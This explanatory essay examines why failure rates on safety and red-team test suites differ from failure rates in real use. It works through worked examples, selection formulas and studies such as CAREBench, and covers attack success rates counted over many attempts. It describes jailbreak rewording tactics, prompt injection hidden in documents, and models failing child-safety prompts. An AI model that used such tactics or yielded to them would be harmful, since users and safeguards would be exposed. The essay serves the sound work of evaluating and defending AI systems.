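# What Curated and Red-Team Test Suites Say About AI Failure Rates in Real Use

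## Test suites, real use and the two failure rates

Developers test AI models before release with test suites, which are fixed sets of prompts or tasks with a rule for grading the model's responses. Some suites measure ability. Safety suites measure how often a model does something it should not, such as helping with a fraud or encouraging self-harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before deploying a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat them as the main evidence for oversight decisions. This evidence is usually a percentage. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (another term for public test suites) and found that 166 rely mainly or wholly on the share of responses that pass or fail.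 Readers may be inclined to treat that share as a forecast of how the model will behave once people use it.

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, June 2026) tests the child safety of seven models with 500 prompts. Some prompts imitate a child who confides suicidal thoughts to a chatbot or has fallen in love with it. Others imitate someone who wants help to groom, track or extort a child. A panel of three language models scores each response from 1 to 5 for how much more feasible it makes harm to a child, and a weighted score of 1.7 or more counts as a failure. Averaged over three runs, the failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 at 21.7% and three other models a little above 30%. These gaps are large compared with the variation between runs, so the suite does separate the models. But the rates measure failures on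 the suite's prompts, so they don't show that GPT-5.4 mishandles more than half of its real conversations with children or about them.

Krishna-Kumar and colleagues describe their result as how often a model engages unacceptably with risky prompts, and they list among the limitations that the suite is "not based on actual LLM usage data". They do claim that the prompts are realistic. Language models generated the prompts, deliberately varying the age, tone and style of the imagined child. A clinical psychologist then reviewed prompts in two mental-health categories, rating 73% of them very realistic and 88% very plausible, and the team revised the ones the psychologist flagged. A practitioner from a children's advocacy centre checked whether a perpetrator or an at-risk child might plausibly write the prompts in other categories. These reviews are good evidence that a model could receive such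 messages, but they don't show how often, which might be once in a thousand conversations or once in ten million.

### Two distributions and two rates

To state the gap exactly, let P be the deployment distribution, which gives how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Let Q be the suite distribution, which gives how often each kind occurs in the suite, or in the process that produced it. For CAREBench, Q can give each of the 500 published prompts a weight of 1/500, or it can describe the larger internal pool from which the team sampled them.

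Let p(x) be the probability that the model fails on prompt x. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe response once and an unsafe one the next time. Kaur cites a test of Anthropic's Claude 2 in which one attack prompt succeeded in about half of the sampled responses, so p(x) for that prompt is near 0.5. p(x) also depends on the grading rule, since a stricter grader finds more failures in the same responses.

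The *suite failure rate* is the average of p(x) over Q, or one minus the pass rate. The *failure rate in use* is the average of p(x) over P. If the model and grader stay the same, p(x) is the same function in both averages and only the weights differ. A *selection effect* is a difference between the two rates caused by the choice of prompts. The 58.0% for GPT-5.4 is an estimate of its suite failure rate. Yu and colleagues recommend calling such figures an "observed frequency" or "sample proportion", because people who read "probability" may generalise beyond the prompts tested.

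### Where the prompts come from

Q depends on how the prompts came to be in the suite, and there are four usual sources.

The most common source of test prompts is researchers writing them by hand. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi et al., 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024 and classed 70 as hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them. The smallest has 40 prompts, which test whether a model will produce hate speech. How often each kind of prompt appears in such a set reflects what its writers thought worth asking.

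Other suites are generated automatically. In the older method, people write sentence templates and a program fills the gaps. HolisticBias, a suite for social bias, combines 26 templates with around 600 descriptions of people to produce roughly 460,000 test cases. Templates account for 26 of the 144 datasets. More recently, language models have written the full prompts, including those in CAREBench and in 21 of the 102 datasets that Röttger and colleagues date to 2023 or later. In generated suites, Q follows the designers' plan. If the plan calls for equal numbers of prompts on fraud and on self-harm, the suite will have them, regardless of what users ask about.

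A third kind of test suite comes from red teams, which are people or programs that try to make a model fail. Early red-team suites came from paid crowdworkers and public competitions, but programs now do much of the work. For the fixed jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, attacker models were instructed to write prompts that would defeat the safety training of earlier GPT models. As expected, those earlier models refused less often than the new one, and OpenAI cautions that the earlier models' scores do not represent performance on real traffic.

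Finally, a developer can filter prompts from production logs, the records of real conversations. These prompts are authentic, but filtering changes their proportions. OpenAI builds its "Production Benchmarks" around logged cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Filters that don't select for failure also change the proportions. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) extracted 14,727 prompts about security and privacy from WildChat, a public collection of 3.2 million conversations between real users and chatbots. It removed duplicates, very long prompts and prompts that opened with known jailbreak phrases. These steps are sensible for studying what people ask, but a question that a thousand people had typed in identical words would count only once, and the deleted jailbreak prompts would not count.

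In the *SafetyPrompts* review, 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their entries from older datasets. The way entries were selected for the older datasets therefore also affects what is in the newer ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's users send it two kinds of prompt. Ordinary prompts make up 99% of real use, and the model fails on 1 in 10,000 of them. Sensitive prompts make up the other 1%, and the model fails on 1 in 10 of them. A tester builds a suite with equal numbers of each kind.

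| Kind of prompt | Share of real use (P) | Share of suite (Q) | Chance of failure (p) | Ratio of P to Q (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 1.98 |
| Sensitive | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The failure rate in use is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001099, or about 0.11%. The suite failure rate is 0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05005, or about 5%. The suite rate is about 46 times the rate in use, even though the model is the same, the grader made no mistakes and any of the prompts could come from a real user.

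The last column holds the quantity that connects the two rates, w(x) = P(x)/Q(x). A prompt with w above 1 is commoner in use than in the suite, and a prompt with w below 1 is rarer. Since P(x) = Q(x)w(x) wherever Q(x) is above zero, the failure rate in use is

Σ P(x) p(x) = Σ Q(x) w(x) p(x),

which is the average of the product w × p over the suite distribution. The average of a product equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. The average of p over Q is the suite failure rate. The average of w over Q is Σ Q(x) × P(x)/Q(x) = Σ P(x), which is 1 as long as the sum takes in all of real use. Hence

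failure rate in use = suite failure rate + Cov_Q(w, p).

In the example, w is 0.98 above its average of 1 for ordinary prompts, and p is 0.04995 below its average. For sensitive prompts, w is 0.98 below its average and p is 0.04995 above. The covariance is therefore −0.98 × 0.04995 = −0.048951, and adding it to the average of p gives 0.05005 − 0.048951 = 0.001099, as before.

The identity shows that a suite can give the right rate without resembling real use. If the model failed equally often on ordinary and sensitive prompts, the covariance would be zero and any mixture of the two would give the right rate. The error comes from a correlation between how over-represented a prompt is and how likely it is to cause failure. Testers who favour hard prompts create this correlation on purpose. They make w low where p is high, so the covariance is negative and the suite rate exceeds the rate in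 use. A suite can also understate the rate. If only 1 in 1,000 of its prompts were sensitive, its failure rate would be about 0.02%, less than a fifth of the true rate in use.

The identity requires the average of w to be 1, which happens only when the suite contains some examples of every kind of prompt that occurs in use. A suite made up entirely of sensitive prompts would have a failure rate of 10% and a covariance of zero (w is 0.01 for every prompt), so the identity would give 10% for a model that fails 0.11% of the time. The suite results contain no information about the other 99% of use, the *uncovered use*. CAREBench has the same limitation because it includes only prompts that its authors think a responsible model should decline or redirect, and nothing like a child's question about fractions.

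OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports both kinds of figure for harassment. The model avoided unsafe output on 82.2% of the challenging harassment prompts, a suite failure rate of 17.8%. From a broadly representative sample of recent conversations, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of the model's conversation turns would contain a potential harassment violation. The first figure is more than 300 times the second. OpenAI calls the method behind the second figure experimental and sometimes significantly biased, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but only an enormous bias could explain the whole gap. Much of the gap presumably comes from turns unrelated to harassment, which count in the denominator of the second rate but not the first.

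### Tests that sample use and tests that seek failure

An *operational test* draws its inputs at random from real or expected use, so Q equals P by design and the suite's failure rate directly estimates the failure rate in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe one at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They sample user messages uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations, keep each conversation through the sampled message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. The sample leaves out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, so P covers only the remaining traffic.

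A *failure-seeking test* uses inputs chosen because they are likely to cause failure. Most red-team suites are of this kind, as are OpenAI's challenging prompts. Software researchers published a formal comparison of operational and failure-seeking testing in 1998. In the worked example, an operational test turns up one failure in about 910 prompts and the evenly split suite one in 20, so a developer who wants failures to study and repair needs far fewer prompts with the second. The difference is larger for very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

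Tests often find no failures, but such a *clean result* still limits how high the failure rate is likely to be. If the model fails at rate q and the n tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench suite, Kaur gives the exact bound as 0.57%, or about one failure in 174. For 2,100 prompts it is 0.14%. Both figures assume independence, but prompts from a single template tend to pass or fail together, which makes the real bound higher.

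The rule bounds the failure rate only for the distribution the tester sampled. If the tester in the worked example runs 10,000 ordinary prompts and no sensitive ones, and ordinary prompts fail at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the run has a 37% chance of showing no failures. The rule then gives an upper bound of 0.03%, which is correct for ordinary prompts, but the failure rate in use is still 0.11%, more than three times the bound. Kaur gives the extreme case, where a model can pass the suite without a failure and still fail almost every user, because its failures all come from prompts that are very rare in the suite but make up nearly all of real use. Any bound on the rate in use therefore requires a linking assumption in addition to the clean result. This is a stated premise about how the suite relates to real use.

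## How the choice of test prompts changes the measured failure rate

In the worked example, the tester set the shares of ordinary and sensitive prompts directly, but designers of real suites arrive at their shares through a series of smaller decisions. They choose which risk categories to cover and how many prompts to give each, then write or collect the prompts. Many keep only the prompts that made some model fail. They delete duplicates and easy items, and later retire items that every new model passes. Each of these decisions changes Q, and most push the suite failure rate above the failure rate in use.

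### Categories and quotas

A safety suite normally leaves out requests that nobody considers risky. Models seldom fail on these, so leaving them out raises the measured failure rate. But the suite also misses any failures in categories its designers didn't think of, however common those failures are.

To examine how wide the choice of prompts usually is, Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 benchmarks by whether people already know of the risk and whether they understand it. In 170 of them (81%), the designers had fixed both the risk and the prompts meant to trigger it, for example with a template that varies the ethnic group in a sentence or a list of known jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new ways to trigger a known risk, often with a program that mutates prompts. Five test for problems that machine-learning researchers have documented but safety testers seldom check, such as poor performance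 on inputs unlike the training data. Two look for behaviour that nobody predicted. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the exact counts as indicative, but miscoding could hardly explain an imbalance this large. Only 72 of the benchmarks explicitly state the limits of their coverage. The 143 that rely on single exchanges don't cover conversations in which the user's intention becomes clear only after several messages.

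Among the categories a suite covers, quotas can make the measured failure rate higher or lower than the rate in real use. Suppose people ask a model about fraud nine times as often as about self-harm, and the model fails on 2% of fraud prompts and 10% of self-harm prompts. Weighted by use, its failure rate across the two categories is 2.8%, but a suite with equal numbers of each gives 6%. If the model instead failed on 10% of fraud prompts and 2% of self-harm prompts, the weighted rate would be 9.2% and the suite would still give 6%. Equal quotas understate the rate whenever the model does worst in the categories people ask about most.

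### Writing and collecting the prompts

A model may fail on some wordings of a request and not on others. Kaur notes that a model can learn to refuse a particular wording without learning to avoid the harm behind it, and that published attacks have succeeded by putting a request in the past tense, in another language, in code or inside a role-play. A suite of blunt requests may therefore understate how often the model fails when users ask less directly. A suite of elaborate jailbreaks will usually overstate the failure rate in real use, since few ordinary users write such prompts.

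Kaur also measured how much two popular suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, differ from ordinary traffic. Both suites consist of requests that a model should refuse. The traffic was 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations between real users and chatbots. One comparison counted shared words, giving rare words more weight, and the other used a neural network to compare meaning. By both measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries (0.18 against 0.057 for shared words, and 0.19 against 0.055 for meaning). When Kaur compared the collections as wholes, AdvBench and HarmBench differed from each other about as much as each differed from the traffic, so running both suites doesn't approximate real use.

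Any themed collection would produce part of this gap. A thousand questions about gardening would also resemble one another more than they resemble general traffic. The distances don't show whether the failure rate in use is higher or lower than the suite rate, because that depends on how often the model fails, not just on how people write. Kaur limits the finding to ordinary use. A suite of attacks could be far from everyday queries but close to what real attackers send, as its designers intend. Checking this would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

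### Keeping the prompts that made a model fail

Selection on failure has an effect that a short derivation makes exact. Suppose testers draw prompts from real use, run an old model once on each, and keep the prompts on which it failed. A prompt x turns up with probability P(x) and stays in with probability p_old(x). Its share of the finished suite is therefore

Q(x) = P(x) p_old(x) / E[p_old],

where E means the average over real use, and dividing by E[p_old] makes the shares add up to 1. A new model's failure rate on this suite is the average of p_new over Q:

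E[p_old × p_new] / E[p_old].

If the testers run the old model again on its own suite, p_new is the same as p_old, and the rate becomes

E[p²] / E[p] = E[p] + Var(p) / E[p].

The variance of p can't be negative, so the old model's failure rate on the suite is never below its rate in use, and it is higher whenever the model fails more often on some prompts than on others. The covariance identity gives the same result, because w(x) equals E[p]/p(x) here, which means the suite most over-represents the prompts that the model fails most often.

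In the two-class example, E[p] is 0.001099 and E[p²] is 0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.1², or about 0.0001. Dividing E[p²] by E[p] gives a failure rate of 9.1% on the suite, about 83 times the rate in real use. Sensitive prompts make up 1% of real use but 91% of the suite.

The 9.1% can mislead anyone measuring progress. When the testers collected the prompts, the old model had failed on every one, a failure rate of 100%. On a fresh run it fails on 9.1%, because it fails on most of the prompts only one time in ten. A developer who retrained the model and saw the rate drop from 100% to 9.1% could credit the training with an elevenfold improvement when the model might not have changed at all. The right baseline is a second run of the old model. That run would also give 100% only if the old model either always or never fails on each prompt, because then E[p²] equals E[p].

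The table applies the formula to three possible successors to the old model. The first fails half as often on sensitive prompts. The second keeps the old model's weaknesses and also fails 5% of the time on a particular 1% of ordinary prompts, which the old model handled as well as the rest. The third has both changes.

| Model | Failure rate in use | Failure rate on the suite |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, run again | 0.110% | 9.1% |
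| Sensitive failures halved | 0.060% | 4.6% |
| New failure on some ordinary prompts | 0.159% | 9.1% |
| Both changes | 0.109% | 4.6% |

The suite's failure rate falls with the improvement on sensitive prompts but barely rises with the new failure, which raises the rate in use by 45%. Only 9% of the suite's prompts are ordinary and only 1% of those are affected, so the new failure adds less than 0.005 percentage points to the suite rate. With both changes, the suite rate would halve even though users would encounter failures as often as before.

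A stricter rule makes the suite even less able to detect new failures on ordinary prompts. Testers who want reproducible failures may keep a prompt only if the old model fails on it twice in a row. The old model's failure rate on the suite is then E[p³]/E[p²], or 10.0%, only slightly above the earlier 9.1%, but the share of ordinary prompts in the suite drops from 9% to about 0.01%. Both rules exclude any prompt on which the old model never fails, so the suite cannot detect a new failure confined to such prompts, no matter how many prompts the testers collect.

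### Removing duplicates and easy items

Deleting duplicate prompts raises the measured failure rate when the model handles the most repeated prompts safely, as it presumably does in ordinary traffic, and lowers the rate when users are sharing an attack that works. Suppose half of 1,000 logged prompts are copies of one question that the model always answers safely, and the model fails on 10 of the other 500. Its failure rate is 1% on the full log and about 2% (10 in 501) after the duplicates are deleted. If the copies were instead a jailbreak that works half the time, the rate would be 26% on the full log and about 2% without the duplicates.

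Removing easy items almost always raises the measured failure rate. Researchers studied this on language benchmarks before chatbots were widely used. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered datasets using one model as an adversary. Their algorithm trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of the examples, discards the examples that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats until there is little more to discard. They tried 18 adversaries on four English datasets. On one dataset, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45% on the remaining examples.

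Human annotators had also agreed least on the surviving examples. Some of these may be difficult, some may be ambiguous, and others may have the wrong answer in the key. Building a safety suite from prompts the model appeared to fail carries the same risk, because it collects the grader's mistakes along with the model's. In the two-class example, only about one response in 900 is a real failure. If the grader also wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, testers who keep every flagged prompt will collect nearly as many false alarms as real failures.

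### Why a filtered suite is unfair to the model that filtered it

Choosing test prompts because they made one model fail also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each fail 10% of the time on their own weakest 1% of prompts and never fail elsewhere, so both fail 0.1% of the time in real use. Suppose also that half of A's weak prompts are weak prompts for B. On a suite of prompts that made A fail, A fails again 10% of the time and B fails 5% of the time, so B appears twice as safe. If the testers instead choose prompts that made B fail, A appears twice as safe.

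Phang and colleagues ranked each model on the full dataset and again on the examples left after filtering with that same model. Nearly every model fell in the rankings, often by several places, and none rose. Rankings also depended on which model did the filtering, partly because filtering with a strong model left all the models with scores so close that a few answers could change their order.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests current language models on grammar in 30 languages. Professional linguists wrote sentences, some correct and some containing an error, and a model had to classify each as correct or incorrect. A sentence qualified only if at least two of five panel models misjudged it. From the qualifying sentences that other linguists had also approved, the team selected mostly those that the most panel models had misjudged. As expected from this selection,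 the panel models ended up at the bottom of the grammar ranking.

To find out how much of this was due to selection, Burkert and colleagues took each panel model in turn and re-scored all the models on the sentences that had qualified without it. Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to the rest of the field, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07 each, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect judgement) where the best model reached only 0.36. Selection also lowered the scores of two later versions of xAI's Grok, even though they were only relatives of a panel model and no linguist had tested sentences against them. Google's and OpenAI's models were hardly affected, although each company had a model on the panel. Burkert and colleagues had kept flagship models off the panel to avoid this bias, and the precaution seems to have worked for the companies at the top of the ranking.

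A filter built on one model can also fail for others. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) examines a bank of multiple-choice legal questions whose makers wanted to exclude items that a model could answer from the options alone. They showed Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 the options without the question and filtered the items until it answered only 20.4% of the remaining ones correctly. Guessing would give a score near chance, so this below-chance figure is a product of the selection. GPT-5.6 answered 51.5% of the same items correctly, also with the question hidden. The filter had removed only the clues that Haiku could use, so a stronger model could still use others.

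*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a medical safety benchmark of Japanese conversations, found no such bias. It used models from five families to filter its material, then compared the safety scores of 15 models from those families with those of three general-purpose models from other families. The difference was not significant (p = 0.30), but with only three outside models, the test would probably have missed a moderate handicap. The result is still consistent with the formula, because filtering lowers a new model's score only to the extent that it fails on the same prompts as the model used for filtering, and a later version of that model may not fail on them.

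The choice of prompts can also distort comparisons between a new model and its predecessors. In a post about the development of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model refuses 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those evaluations, like the fixed jailbreak tests in Astra's system card, use prompts written to defeat earlier models, some of the 32.5-point gap comes from the choice of prompts. Astra may well be more robust, but in that case the gap would not reliably show how much more.

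Testers can avoid this problem in two ways. They can compare two models only on prompts that were selected without using either model, as Burkert and colleagues did in their re-scoring, or they can run new attacks against every model. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) suggests competitions that compare how difficult it is to collect valid examples that defeat each of several systems. Such a competition tests the models on equal terms, but it still doesn't measure how often they fail in real use.

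### Retired items and the warnings in system cards

A prompt that every new model passes no longer separates good models from bad ones, so developers have reason to drop it. Dropping it raises the suite's failure rate. If a model fails on 50 prompts out of 1,000 and the developer retires 600 that every model passes, the failure rate goes from 5% to 12.5% with no change in the model. If developers do this over several generations, the published failure rate can stay level while the models improve. They also lose the ability to detect whether a later model has gotten worse at what the retired prompts tested. Bowman and Dahl made the same objection to filtering a benchmark against a model, which can remove coverage of skills that the task requires but the model has already mastered.

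OpenAI introduced its Production Benchmarks because models had come close to the top score on its earlier "Standard" evaluations. In the Astra card, it also dropped two tests of prompt injection, in which hostile text hidden in a web page or document is meant to redirect the model. OpenAI describes the Production Benchmarks in that card as "representative of challenging examples from production data", but cautions that error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant includes the same caution. The tests of how Astra treats users under 18 draw on some of the most difficult cases from production, and OpenAI says the results are not "estimates of how frequently these behaviors occur in typical production use".

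These warnings are accurate and clear. OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty, so the suite rates probably overestimate failure rates in average traffic. But the warnings include no conversion factor, and OpenAI's two harassment figures for GPT-5.5 differed by a factor of more than 300.

### When developers fix the failures they find

So far the model has stayed the same while the prompts changed. But developers test a model partly to repair it, and a suite is even harder to interpret once they have repaired the failures it found. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) analysed how often a conventional program would still fail in use after testers had run a given number of tests and repaired every failure they found. They compared operational tests with failure-seeking tests, which they called "debug testing".

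In their model, a program has several faults, and each fault is a set of inputs that a single repair would correct. Fault i causes a failure in a fraction q_i of real uses, and a failure-seeking test hits it with probability d_i. A fault survives only if every test misses it, which has probability (1 − q_i)ᵀ for T operational tests and (1 − d_i)ᵀ for T failure-seeking tests. The average failure rate in use after the repairs is therefore

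Σ q_i (1 − q_i)ᵀ after operational testing, and

Σ q_i (1 − d_i)ᵀ after failure-seeking testing.

Frankl and colleagues assume that testers notice every failure, that each repair removes the whole fault and creates no new one, and that no two faults overlap.

Suppose a program has two faults, a common one that causes a failure in 1 of every 1,000 uses and a rare one that causes a failure in 1 of every million. If each failure-seeking test has a 1% chance of triggering the rare fault and no chance of triggering the common one, 1,000 tests will almost certainly find the rare fault. Once the testers repair it, the program passes the whole suite but still fails about once in 1,000 uses, practically as often as before. If the testers instead run 1,000 operational tests, which sample real use, they will almost certainly miss the rare fault but have a 63% chance of finding the common one. After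 repairs, the program will have on average about 0.37 failures per 1,000 uses.

Frankl and colleagues call the first outcome the "debugger's nightmare". The testers find failure after failure, but the program hardly improves because users rarely meet those failures. The number of failures found and the final pass rate don't reveal this problem, so testers would need to know how often each fault occurs in use to detect it.

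The average of 0.37 also covers a wide spread. After 1,000 operational tests, there is a 37% chance that the common fault is still there and the program fails once in 1,000 uses, and a 63% chance that only the one-in-a-million fault remains. Pizza and Strigini (1998), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, argued that developers should look at this spread as well as the average. They imagined one testing method that leaves programs with an average failure rate of 1% and another that leaves 1.5%. The first leaves 4% of programs with a rate above 2.5%, while the second leaves fewer than 0.1% that bad, so a developer who has to keep the rate under 2.5% should prefer the second despite its worse average. When they took the spread into account, Pizza and Strigini found stronger arguments for operational testing than earlier studies had.

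Failure-seeking tests do better than operational tests when testers' instincts lead them to the common fault. If each test had a 1% chance of hitting the common fault and no chance of hitting the rare one, 1,000 tests would almost certainly find the common fault and leave about one failure per million uses. The same number of operational tests would leave roughly 350 times as many on average. For a program with a single fault, Frankl and colleagues show that failure-seeking tests do better whenever d, the chance that one of them hits the fault, is greater than q, the chance that the fault causes a failure in a single use. If failure-seeking tests cost more to run, the same budget covers fewer of them, so each must be likely enough to hit the fault to make up for the smaller number. In this example, a hundred failure-seeking tests do about as well as a thousand operational ones, so a failure-seeking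 test can cost up to about ten times as much and still be worth running.

The better method can also change as testing goes on. In another of their examples, a program has one fault that causes 1 failure per 1,000 uses and 19 smaller faults that each cause 1 per 10,000. The failure-seeking tests are good at finding the large fault and very poor at finding the others. After 400 tests, they leave an average of 2.26 failures per 1,000 uses, slightly fewer than the 2.50 that operational tests leave. The two methods are equal after about 1,300 tests. After 10,000, operational testing leaves 0.7 failures per 1,000 uses, while failure-seeking testing leaves 1.9 because all the small faults remain. Frankl and colleagues admit that they had to adjust the numbers carefully to produce the early lead, but the later result doesn't depend on such adjustment.

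But for very rare and very serious failures, a deliberate search is the only realistic way to find and repair them, because operational tests will almost never trigger them. That is a good reason to red-team a language model for help with weapons, for example. Frankl and colleagues point out, however, that even a successful search can't demonstrate how reliable the program has become, which is a reason not to treat the pass rate afterwards as a measure of how often the model fails in use.

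### Whether repairs carry over to prompts the testers never tried

The assumption that each repair removes a whole fault is less likely to hold for language models than for the programs Frankl and colleagues had in mind. Correcting a wrong formula in a program corrects it for every input that uses it, but a developer who trains a model on prompts it got wrong can't tell without further testing which other prompts the training has affected. Suppose a model mishandles a million different prompts, all equally common, and training repairs only the 1,000 in the suite. The suite failure rate falls to zero, but users meet only 0.1% fewer failures. If the training instead teaches the model to recognise what the million prompts have in common, nearly all of the failures may disappear. The suite failure rate is zero in both cases, so developers need prompts that played no part in the repair to tell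 them apart.

Half of the prompts in each of OpenAI's fixed jailbreak evaluations of Astra came from a held-out attacker, a program whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training. Astra refused at high rates across these evaluations. A high overall refusal rate limits how high the failure rate on the held-out half can be. If Astra refuses 95% of all the prompts, it fails on at most 10% of those from the held-out attacker. OpenAI also tested Astra against held-out attackers that hold a conversation with the model and adapt to its answers. OpenAI describes these as "quite different" from the attackers used in training. Astra resisted them better than earlier models did, which OpenAI calls promising evidence that Astra's robustness generalises.

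The results make it unlikely that Astra merely memorised the attacks it had trained on. They leave more doubt about how Astra would handle new attacks that people invent, because the held-out attackers are also OpenAI's own and may use similar methods to the ones that supplied the training data.

The card's figures for prompt injection are more dramatic but are weaker evidence on this point. Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, so the share of successful attacks fell by a factor of about 18. But the tests came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teaming system, and OpenAI had used the same approach to train the model to resist such attacks. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI also re-runs jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. This is a sensible way to catch old failures that return, but a pass shows only that Astra still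 resists those known jailbreaks.

Kaur recommends that developers report success rates for known and novel attacks separately, along with how consistently the model behaves when testers reword the same request. Comparing the two success rates would show how far repairs carry over to novel attacks. If a repair cut the success rate from 40% to 8% for attacks of the kind used in training, and from 40% to 24% for held-out attacks, half of the improvement would have carried over. Developers would need to run the old model on both sets too, since a low success rate for held-out attacks could also mean that those attacks had never worked well.

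## What an attack success rate counts

Red-team studies usually report an *attack success rate*. In most studies, this is the share of attack goals that the attacker reached, rather than the share of attempts that worked. The number of attempts allowed per goal ranges from one to several hundred. A goal is something the model should not do, such as write a phishing page or pass a user's private data to a stranger. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines the conditions under which two such rates can be meaningfully compared, and concludes that published comparisons often do not meet those conditions.

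### The threat model behind the percentage

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate like the survival rate in a medical trial, as an estimate for a population larger than the group tested. They define that population with a *probabilistic threat model*. It specifies a distribution of goals, D, from which the test prompts should be sampled, and the attacker's conditions, C, such as the resources available and whether the attacker can develop attacks on the target model itself or has to use a different one. It also includes a success criterion, s, which is the judgment an ideal expert would make of each response. The actual grader only approximates s. D plays the same role for attacks as Q does for a suite, so it need not resemble what real attackers want.

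Testers also need a rule for combining attempts. Let p(g) be the chance that a single attempt at goal g succeeds under the stated conditions and criterion. If they make K independent attempts at each goal and count the goal as reached when any attempt works, the attack success rate estimates

α(K) = E[1 − (1 − p(g))ᴷ],

where E is the average over D. With K = 1, this is simply the average of p(g). With a larger K it is a different quantity, and it can be close to 1 for a model that resists nearly every single attempt.

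### When two rates can be compared

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison is sound if it meets two conditions. The first, *conceptual coherence*, requires the underlying quantities to be worth comparing. Comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate fails this condition, however large the trial. The second, *measurement validity*, requires each reported rate to accurately measure its quantity.

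Their main example of incoherence comes from Huang and colleagues (2023), who compared two ways of jailbreaking Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model and reported success rates of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for an established one. Their method generated 392 responses to each harmful prompt, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the grader. The established method generated one response per prompt. If a prompt has just a 1% chance of succeeding each time, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two rates don't show which method is better.

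To see how much the extra tries mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models with the same 100 prompts. They drew 49 responses to each prompt under each of 49 settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words. The one-attempt success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random.

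Both results can hold because the many-attempt rate depends on how success is spread across prompts. Suppose 20 prompts in 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do. The rate is 20% after one attempt and 20% after 49. If every prompt instead succeeds one time in five, the rate is 20% after one attempt but practically 100% after 49. More randomness gave many prompts that had almost never worked a small chance of working, which moved the Llama models part of the way from the first pattern towards the second.

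A second experiment suggests that repetition may explain much of the apparent success of elaborate jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues (2024) tested 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about 50 attempts per prompt, against a baseline of sending the plain prompt once. On Llama 2 7B, the baseline scored 0.31 and the best method 0.88, while many of the other methods scored below 0.6. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain prompts 50 times each, at a highly random setting, the rate was 0.83. Their grader was different, so the remaining five-point gap means little, but most of the original 57-point gap disappeared once the plain prompts had as many tries.

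The same prompts also illustrate a failure of validity. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, and reported a success rate above 0.80 for political prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten political prompts and found only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. One of the adult-content prompts asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. A model that answers such questions has done nothing wrong, so a high rate is weak evidence about its safety. Grader error can also distort comparisons. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a grader that is 80% accurate on each of two equally vulnerable systems gives them success rates of 60% and 46%.

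### One attempt, ten attempts, a hundred

The success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, rose steeply with the number of attempts. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribed a chart of the results from the launch announcement. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. According to Anthropic's system card, the test is a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan that covers prompt injection and other attacks on models that use software tools, with results reported at the same three attempt counts.

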